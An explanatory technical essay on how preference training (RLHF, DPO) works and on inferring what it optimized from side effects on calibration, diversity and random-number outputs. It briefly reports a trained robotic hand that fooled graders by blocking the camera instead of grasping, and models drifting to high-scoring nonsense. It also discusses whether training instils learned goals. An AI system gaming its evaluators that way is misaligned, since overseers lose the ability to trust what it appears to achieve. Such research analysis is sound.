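# Inferring what preference training optimized from its effects on calibration, diversity and randomness

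## How preference training works and what its side effects are

Preference training is a stage in making a language model. Developers collect judgments from people or other AI models about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Nearly every chat assistant has gone through some version of it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

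Preference training also has unintended effects on qualities that graders were not asked to judge. OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4 worse at matching its confidence to its accuracy on question answering. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this result alongside several reports of models whose answers became less varied.

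Developers write down only some of what preference training optimizes. The rest depends on the graders' habits, the choice of data and the algorithm. Side effects are interesting partly because they may reveal something about this unwritten part, and perhaps about whether the model has acquired a goal of its own. But several parts of the training procedure could cause the same side effect, so this section explains the procedure first.

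### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it works through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

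where D is the set of training texts and π_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, derive this loss from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: the average, over samples from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Minimizing the divergence between the text and the model comes to the same thing as minimizing the loss above. So if a phrase continues one way in half of all texts and another way in the other half, the best the model can do is to predict each with probability one half.

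Pretraining produces a base model, which does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

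Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for the first part of that difference. It trains the model to imitate good answers to prompts, using the same next-token loss but computing it only over the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became standard, used roughly ten thousand such examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million. SFT can raise the probability of an example answer but provides no way to mark another answer as worse.

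Comparisons supply that. A grader sees a prompt x with two answers and picks one. To turn many such picks into something a training algorithm can use, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the grader's choice depends on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

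If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, and its training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded choices.

Comparisons determine how an answer ranks against others to the same prompt, but not whether it is good. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons also don't record why a grader chose an answer. In Zhao's example, a grader compares two answers to a medical question and picks a cautious one that admits uncertainty over a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the choice depended on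 caution or on length. Graders also disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77%, and the usual method treats the disagreement as noise.

In the reinforcement-learning stage the model writes complete answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and the algorithm shifts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

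$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which the stage began. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.05. At that setting, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly approximates human preferences, having been fitted to a finite set of comparisons. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, models often drift into nonsensical text that scores well. The distribution that maximizes the expression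 is the reference distribution with each answer reweighted by e^{r/β}.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving that last relation for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and in a comparison between two answers to one prompt the extra term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with the loss

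$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right).$$

Each step pushes the chosen answer up relative to the rejected one, and pushes less as the gap over the reference model grows.

Many recipes then add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program, rather than a person or a learned judge, checks whether the mathematics is right or the tests pass (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Recent pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, and others for which developers train separate specialists (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then distil them into one model. Claims about what "preference training" did to a released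 model are therefore often about the combined effect of several stages.

### Calibration, entropy and diversity

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer letter in a multiple-choice test, or a percentage it writes out. For free answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ask the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and use the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. They found that base models are well calibrated on this measure when replying in a word or a sentence, although pretraining does not explicitly train for this, and that the calibration breaks down after instruction tuning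 by reinforcement learning.

Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error. This groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 75% right, and answers 40 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low error doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an error of zero. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notable overconfidence in all four preference-tuned open models it examines.

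Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, regardless of which answers are correct. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. A model that picks evenly among the numbers from 1 to 10 has an entropy of 3.3 bits. A model that picks 7 with probability 0.9 and the other numbers equally often has an entropy of about 0.8 bits.

Diversity is a looser notion, because two answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. Kirk and colleagues separate diversity within a prompt from diversity across prompts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, score the variety in each set of 16 and average the scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they take one answer per prompt and score the variety of those answers together. For example, a model that always answers "Max" when asked to name a dog and "Luna" when asked to name a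 cat has no diversity within either prompt, but its answers differ across the two. In their summarization experiments, RLHF reduced within-prompt diversity sharply compared with SFT, on measures of both wording and meaning, but reduced diversity across prompts only a little. A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, showed no real difference.

Newer results make it harder to say which stage is responsible for the loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through every stage on 15 tasks. Sixteen samples from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, and sixteen from the final models about 1.8. In the version that reasons at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning and DPO another 4%. In the version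 that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. Comparing only the base and final reasoning models would not have shown that SFT, rather than preference training, caused most of the loss.

### Four meanings of "optimized"

Saying that training optimized a model for something can mean four different things. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which the four differ. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional scene, using feedback from people who saw only flat renderings of it. The hand learned to move between the graders' viewpoint and the object instead of reaching the object, and the graders could not tell the difference on the screen.

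The developers wanted a hand that grasps an object. The training objective they wrote down was a high score from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of flat images, and it did not explicitly require contact with the object. The effective objective is what the data, reward, penalty and optimizer together favoured in practice, which here was a hand that looks right from one camera angle.

The learned goal, if there is one, is an outcome that the trained system represents and chooses its actions to bring about. The behaviour so far doesn't settle what that outcome is. The hand's controller might represent "be between the camera and the object", or something closer to "please the viewer". It might also represent no outcome and just repeat movements that scored well in training. Moving the camera after training would help show whether the controller has a goal, provided it can sense where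 the camera is. Moving the hand into the new line of sight would suggest that it does, while returning the hand to the old spot would suggest a habit.

Learned goals can also differ from the effective objective. Casper and colleagues point out that even when every reward is correct, a system can learn to pursue something else that was correlated with the reward during training. Side effects bear most directly on the effective objective, and inferring a learned goal from that objective requires further evidence.

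### Off-target properties

A property of a model's behaviour is off-target if no label, rubric or reward was meant to address it. We can test this by imagining two models that differ only in that property and checking that nothing in the grading instructions, rubric or reward code directs a higher score to one of them. Whether a model asked for a random number says 4 or 7 is off-target under almost any rubric. Stated confidence is no longer off-target once graders are instructed to reward honesty about uncertainty. Diversity is usually off-target because it belongs to a whole distribution of answers, which a grader looking at two answers to one prompt cannot see.

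Whether a property is off-target depends on intent, so a property can be off-target even if graders reward it. For example, graders may mark down answers containing "probably" without any instruction about hedging, simply because they find unhedged answers more convincing. Casper and colleagues describe another way that training can reward confidence unintentionally. If confident wording and correct content tend to occur together in the base model's answers, a reward model can learn that confidence is good and reinforce it everywhere, including where the content is wrong. Length can be reinforced in a similar way. Zhao gives the example of graders who prefer detailed answers because the short ones omit qualifications, which teaches the model to be long-winded.

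Preference training can also have side effects that were never rewarded. Pretraining favours matching the frequencies in the text, whereas reinforcement learning favours giving high probability to whatever scores highest. Casper and colleagues imagine an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. This makes its answers less varied, even though no one disliked the variety, and leaves the user better off.

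### What a side effect is evidence for

Overconfidence after preference training is thus compatible with graders who punish hedging, and also with graders who do not care about it. The way to weigh such explanations is Bayes' rule, which Chaudhari and colleagues also use to describe how a reward model infers a reward from feedback. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observed side effect E,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

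The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. A side effect supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals.

How strongly a side effect supports one explanation over another depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, let H₁ be that graders marked down hedged answers, and H₂ that they were indifferent to hedging and the optimization sharpened the model's probabilities anyway. Suppose the two are equally likely at first. If the tuned model is overconfident on trivia, which has probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.75 under H₂, the ratio is 1.2 and H₁ rises from 50% to 55%. A narrower observation would be that the model has stopped saying "probably" on questions where its answers still vary from sample to sample. If that has probability 0.6 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, the ratio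 is 6 and H₁ rises from 50% to 86%.

Even the 86% assumes that one of these two explanations is correct. A third possibility is that the model copied SFT examples that contained no hedges. This might also give the narrower observation a probability of 0.6, in which case the observation could not distinguish it from H₁. Checking whether the SFT model had already dropped its "probably" would distinguish them.

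If diversity falls because the reward pulls the model too far from its reference, a stronger KL penalty should restore some of it. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, within-prompt diversity fell further. They don't explain the result, which comes from one set of summarization experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it would be unlikely if distance from the reference were the cause.

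## Choosing the models and conditions to compare

The simplest way to look for side effects is to give a base model and a chat model the same prompts and compare the answers. This can show that something changed, but not which of the training stages between the two models caused it. The chat model also usually receives its prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and the template alone can make answers less varied.

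### The text-davinci-002 mistake

In a widely read 2022 online post, a researcher compared how two OpenAI models responded when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Depending on how the prompt was worded, text-davinci-002 gave its most likely number between about 10% and 70% of the probability. It still favoured one number when the prompt described the roll of a fair die. The researcher believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model and named RLHF as the cause in the post's title. The result seemed a very clear example of a side effect of RLHF, since graders were unlikely to have rewarded 97.

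But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Its documentation described supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that graders had rated 7 out of 7. The researcher published a correction and changed the title. The choice of base model was probably wrong too, because text-davinci-002 seems to have come from a later model, code-davinci-002. That error made little difference here because the two base models gave similar random numbers.

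Other researchers then ran a follow-up that included text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. That model did not show the strong preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. The researchers had first used davinci as the base model, and on one prompt it had by far the lowest entropy. When they switched to code-davinci-002, no prompt gave such a stark result.

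This doesn't show that SFT narrows models while RLHF has no such effect. An OpenAI researcher said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by training on their outputs. And fine-tuning on answers that graders rated 7 out of 7 selects for what graders like, even with the ordinary next-token loss.

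The follow-up also measured only the entropy of the next token, on prompts about numbers. A model that ends every story at a wedding party may still have many ways to phrase each sentence, so its next-token entropy could look normal. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, instead studied 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models. Successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author. Hamilton attributes this to overfitting during alignment training, but comparing released versions can't separate the effects of the different stages of that training.

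### Measuring each stage

Having the intermediate models helps a great deal. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the preferred answers for SFT, then trained two separate models from each SFT model, one with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and one with DPO.

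At each stage they computed the perplexity of the model's own answers, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain per token as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. Lower values indicate narrower output. The last column below gives the share of the total fall that had happened by the end of SFT.

| Model | Base | SFT | PPO | DPO | SFT's share of the fall (to PPO / to DPO) |
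|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 | 92% / 82% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 | 40% / 37% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 | 75% / 89% |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 42% / 64% |

Perplexity falls by 0.85 between the base and PPO versions of Pythia 1.4B. Someone who compared only those two versions might attribute the whole fall to RLHF, but 0.78 of it came from SFT. At 2.8B, SFT accounts for only 0.14 of a fall of 0.35. There is no steady trend with size. The pattern isn't explained by learning rates either, which Li and colleagues lowered for larger models. SFT at 6.9B used a learning rate 25 times lower than at 2.8B and reduced perplexity more than three times as much.

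Li and colleagues used prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. They generated answers at temperature 0.5 with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so the perplexities describe a sharpened version of each model's output. The reported spread, at most 0.03, comes from repeated generations and doesn't show whether a second training run would divide the fall in perplexity between stages in the same way.

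In the same models, other side effects came from different stages. SFT caused most of the rise in agreement with stereotyped statements and most of the drop in truthfulness, whereas leaks of private information increased mainly during PPO and DPO. Finding which stage caused one side effect therefore doesn't show which stage caused the others.

Even a careful stage comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an objective, because each stage usually brings new data along with a new loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes this problem in its own results on OLMo-2-7B, where recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at SFT, then to 49 and 48 at the two later stages. Either the SFT loss or the SFT examples could be responsible for the drop at SFT.

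There is good evidence that the examples matter. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures the probability that two of a model's outputs match and compares it with the same probability in the population that the model should represent. More fine-tuning on data from that population brought the two probabilities closer together. So fine-tuning need not narrow a model if its examples are as varied as the target. In Olmo 3, the large loss of diversity at SFT occurred in the reasoning version, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is because its examples came from only two teacher models. They also note that earlier studies blamed DPO for narrowing in stories, the reward step in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Those studies used different data, so they could all be right. Separating the effect of the data from that of the loss function would require training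 on the same answers with two loss functions, or keeping the loss function fixed and changing the answers.

The model each training stage started from also needs checking. The SFT stage of Olmo 3's direct-answer version started from the reasoning version's SFT model rather than the base model. The 38% loss of diversity at that stage is relative to the base model. Relative to its starting point, the stage increased diversity, recovering a median of 40% of what the earlier SFT had removed.

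### Chat templates and prompts

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, isolated the effect of the chat template by giving five tuned models the same instructions in the full template and as bare text, without changing the weights. Across nine tasks, bare text produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, the average distance in meaning between two answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

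One of the five models, Tülu 3's SFT model, had not gone through preference optimization. Its score on the same task still rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when Yun and colleagues removed the template, so a template can narrow answers without preference optimization. They also replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, or with plain words for the two speakers, and both formats still gave less variety than bare text. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn during fine-tuning to associate the layout of a dialogue with a narrow range of replies.

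The size of the template's effect matters for any comparison with a base model. Suppose the base model scored 0.45 (an invented figure) on the story task. Compared with that score, the chat model would show a 57% loss of diversity with its template, but a 15% loss if both models were tested on bare text. The first figure is closer to what users of the chat model experience. Testing both models in both formats is the best way to find out what training changed, because training also taught the chat model how to respond to the template.

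Removing the template also tests a tuned model under conditions that differ from its training, so some of the extra variety may just be error. In a 3-billion-parameter model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned, removing the template lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 39% to 24%, though it raised accuracy on coding problems.

In a related test, Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from reasoning before it answered. They conclude that this recovers no diversity, but their detailed results show an exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where the diversity score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The share of these summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%.

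A base model often drifts off topic when given only a question, and most diversity scores count that as variety. A few-shot prompt, which puts several example questions and answers before the real one, helps keep the model on task. The examples can also influence the answer. For instance, random numbers in the examples may affect which number the model produces next. It's therefore worth using several sets of examples and giving the tuned model the same ones.

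Tuned models can be just as sensitive to the prompt. In the 2022 experiments, text-davinci-002 gave a relatively flat spread of random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python programming session. Putting the same code into a chat worked much less well.

### Sampling settings and seeds

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.94 can still sample another, but a model that gives it 0.96 cannot, so a small difference between two models can look like a total collapse in diversity.

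The next-token loss and the KL penalty both normally use the probabilities at temperature 1 without truncation, so those are the ones to compare. For short answers, researchers can often read the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.95. They also tested the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1 with p = 0.7, and found that their own settings had reduced its diversity of meaning by 11% on average, which is small compared with the 62% loss at SFT. But the recommended settings also truncate heavily, so the test doesn't show how varied the base model would be without truncation.

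Repeated samples from one model show how much its answers vary, but not how much the result depends on chance during training. A preference for 97 might come from the order of the examples in one training run, in which case the choice of 97 over other numbers would be no evidence about the reward. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the preference for a few numbers recurs, and whether those numbers stay the same. This takes a lot of compute for large models but is feasible for small ones.

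### Base models that have already seen chat data

Some models released as base models already behave like assistants. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

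Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer data from chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on each question and answer joined as a single text, which would make its pretraining resemble SFT. Its benchmark scores fit this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2% across five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 23.8% with four worked examples and 0.0% with a template written for another model. The last two figures also show that a few-shot prompt or a template can make a base model look much less capable than it is.

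If pretraining has already made a base model answer more like a chatbot, comparing it with its tuned version will underestimate what fine-tuning does to a model that has seen only ordinary text. The problem probably extends beyond Qwen, since web pages collected after 2022 are likely to include some chatbot output. Liu and colleagues' test of bare questions is an easy first check, but searching the pretraining data is better where developers have released it.

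### Models with public intermediate stages

Several open projects have released the models from their intermediate training stages. Zephyr, from Hugging Face, has an SFT model and a DPO model built on Mistral 7B, and researchers have used the Mistral–Zephyr pair to study calibration. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has separate models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It starts from Llama 3.1, a family researchers have also tested on random numbers. The pretraining data for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 are not public, so it is hard to rule out that they include chatbot text.

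The same institute's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 avoid that difficulty because the institute has published their pretraining data and the models from each stage. Olmo 3 also includes RL-Zero models, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Two of the six RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues tested belong to the newer Olmo 3.1 and were trained for more steps.

On average, the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This may be only weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity, because in some respects the training had not changed these models much. Their accuracy on grade-school mathematics was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final reasoning model. A fair comparison needs models that have improved by similar amounts. Some RL-Zero releases include models saved at many points during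 training, which would let researchers match them more closely.

Before attributing a side effect to preference optimization, an investigator should:

- find out which model each stage started from, and where its training answers came from
- measure the property at every available stage, including both sides of preference optimization
- test the base and tuned models with and without the chat template
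- use several sets of few-shot examples, and record how often each model fails to answer the question
- sample at temperature 1 without truncation, or use the probabilities directly
- repeat the training with different seeds, or treat small differences between stages as unresolved
- check whether the base model already answers bare questions like an assistant

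## Working out what an objective should do to the output distribution

Measuring each training stage shows where a side effect appeared. To tell whether the objective explains it, we also need to know what the objective would produce if training followed it perfectly. For the KL-penalized objective, we can derive this exactly in a few lines.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, so that π(y) is the probability of answer y. Writing out the KL penalty as an average over the model's own answers gives

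$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since r(y) equals β log e^{r(y)/β}, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference probability of each answer, reweighted by its reward. These weights don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution π*:

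$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β log Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that if a model cannot represent π* exactly, its optimum is the distribution it can represent with the smallest divergence from π*. Preference optimization with a KL penalty therefore trains the model to imitate a target distribution defined by the reference model, the reward and β.

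Suppose a reference model, asked for an integer from 0 to 10, picks 7 with probability 0.15. The reward model gives 7 a score 0.2 higher than the other numbers, which all score the same. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the weight of 7 by e² ≈ 7.39, from 0.15 to 1.11, while the other ten numbers keep a total weight of 0.85. The probability of 7 becomes 1.11/1.96, or about 57%. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the probability of 7 becomes about 91%.

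An advantage of 0.4 at β = 0.1 would also give 91%, because r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β. Someone who sees 7 rise from 15% to 91% can work out that its advantage was four times β, but can't calculate the advantage itself without knowing β.

The advantage of 0.2 in this example is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that graders would choose 7 over another number 55% of the time. The optimum raises these 55-to-45 odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 20, which turns a slight preference into a factor of about 55. So a large side effect doesn't imply that graders strongly preferred the property, or that the reward model scored it much higher.

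In the same example, each of the other ten numbers should fall to about half its former probability at β = 0.1. If 3 fell much further than 8, either their rewards differed or training did not reach the optimum.

### The Bayesian reading and the implicit reward

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^{r/β} is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the odds on 7 start at 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.18. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 7.39 gives odds of 1.30, or a probability of 57%, as before.

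Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the reward acts as a finite amount of evidence, so the other answers keep some probability. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the chosen one, and either could cause a loss of diversity.

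The analogy with evidence is limited because developers choose how strong the evidence is. Halving β squares e^{r/β} without anyone collecting another preference comparison. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing such settings. And since the "posterior" favors answers that score well, its probabilities need not match how often the answers are correct.

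Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the same formula to express the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example at β = 0.1, the probability of 7 rose from 0.15 to 0.566, which gives it an implicit reward of 0.133. The other numbers each have an implicit reward of −0.067. The difference is 0.2, the advantage we started with.

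Z(x) cancels only between answers to the same prompt, so the implicit reward can show which of two such answers training favoured, but not whether training favoured an answer to one prompt more than an answer to a different prompt.

You can also compute the log-ratio for two models whose differences didn't come from preference optimization. For davinci and text-davinci-002, the formula would give 97 a high implicit reward, even though OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio can be interpreted as an implicit reward only if the tuned model was trained from the reference model with something close to this objective.

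### Where the reward is flat

If two answers have the same reward, e^{r/β} is the same for both, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same in π* as in the reference model, for any β. If every answer to a prompt has the same reward, π* is the reference distribution.

This gives us a test for off-target properties. If the reward doesn't depend on which random number a model picks, exact optimization should leave the distribution of numbers unchanged. If the distribution changes, at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false.

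The change may have happened at an earlier stage. The prediction covers only what happens after SFT, so measuring the SFT model would show whether the change was already present.

The reward model may also score the eleven answers unequally, even if the graders were indifferent. An investigator who has the reward model can score all eleven and compare the gaps with β. At β = 0.05, a gap of only 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 2.7, and a reward model fitted to noisy comparisons could easily have gaps of that size by chance.

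The reward applies to whole answers, so scoring only the numbers isn't enough. Suppose the reference model gives a bare number in 75% of replies, choosing 7 in 10% of those, and adds an explanation in the other 25%, choosing 7 in 30% of those. Overall, it picks 7 with probability 0.15. If the reward is 0.2 higher for replies with explanations, whatever the number, then at β = 0.1 explanations rise from 25% to 71% of replies and 7 rises from 15% to 24%. The increase in 7s comes entirely from the increase in explanations. To detect this, an investigator can check whether the choice of number has changed within each kind of reply.

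Another possibility is spillover between prompts. The derivation treats each prompt separately, but the same parameters produce all the answers, so training a model to be decisive about facts might make it decisive about dice as well. The KL penalty may not prevent this, because training computes it only on the training prompts. If none of those prompts asks for a random number, the model's random numbers can drift far from the reference distribution without directly increasing the penalty. Once scoring has ruled out a gap in the reward, one could test for spillover by adding prompts that ask for random numbers to the training set, with a constant reward. If the numbers then stay close to the reference distribution, spillover was probably responsible.

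The remaining candidate is the optimizer, which may stop short of the optimum or drift away from it. Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiments show some sign of this, since a stronger KL penalty reduced within-prompt diversity even though it brings the optimal policy π* closer to the SFT model.

### Why the target is often narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost diversity is often what developers have asked for without realizing it. They take the ratio of two answers' probabilities in π*, so that Z cancels:

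$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

When two answers are equally probable under the reference model, a small difference in reward can make one far more probable than the other in the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a regularization strength of β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If a reward model gives ten good stories slightly different scores, the target distribution can therefore put almost all its probability on one of them.

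Equal rewards avoid this problem but do not add diversity that the reference model lacked. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a correct solution typically scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. If the reference model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, so does π*. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but does not change the ratio between the two correct methods.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one is more probable after training. In one simulation with 100 possible answers, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two of them rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model made the lower-scoring one 6.7 times as probable. The formula predicts that the two will be equally probable at β = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13. In the trained distribution, the higher-scoring answer overtook the lower-scoring one as β was reduced from 0.15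 to 0.10.

The claim that the objective is "designed" to collapse is therefore stronger for unequal rewards than for equal ones. With unequal rewards and a small β, the target can be much narrower than the reference model, whereas equal rewards leave it exactly as varied among the correct answers as the reference model was. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as failures because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. The difference matters for explaining a change during training, because with equal rewards we should expect no narrowing among correct answers.

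Other papers appear to disagree about whether the penalty causes or prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it prevents collapse, because π* gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. This is correct, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ makes no practical difference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reward maximization and treats the penalty as counteracting it. This fits the formula for π* when rewards differ, because a weaker penalty then makes the target narrower.

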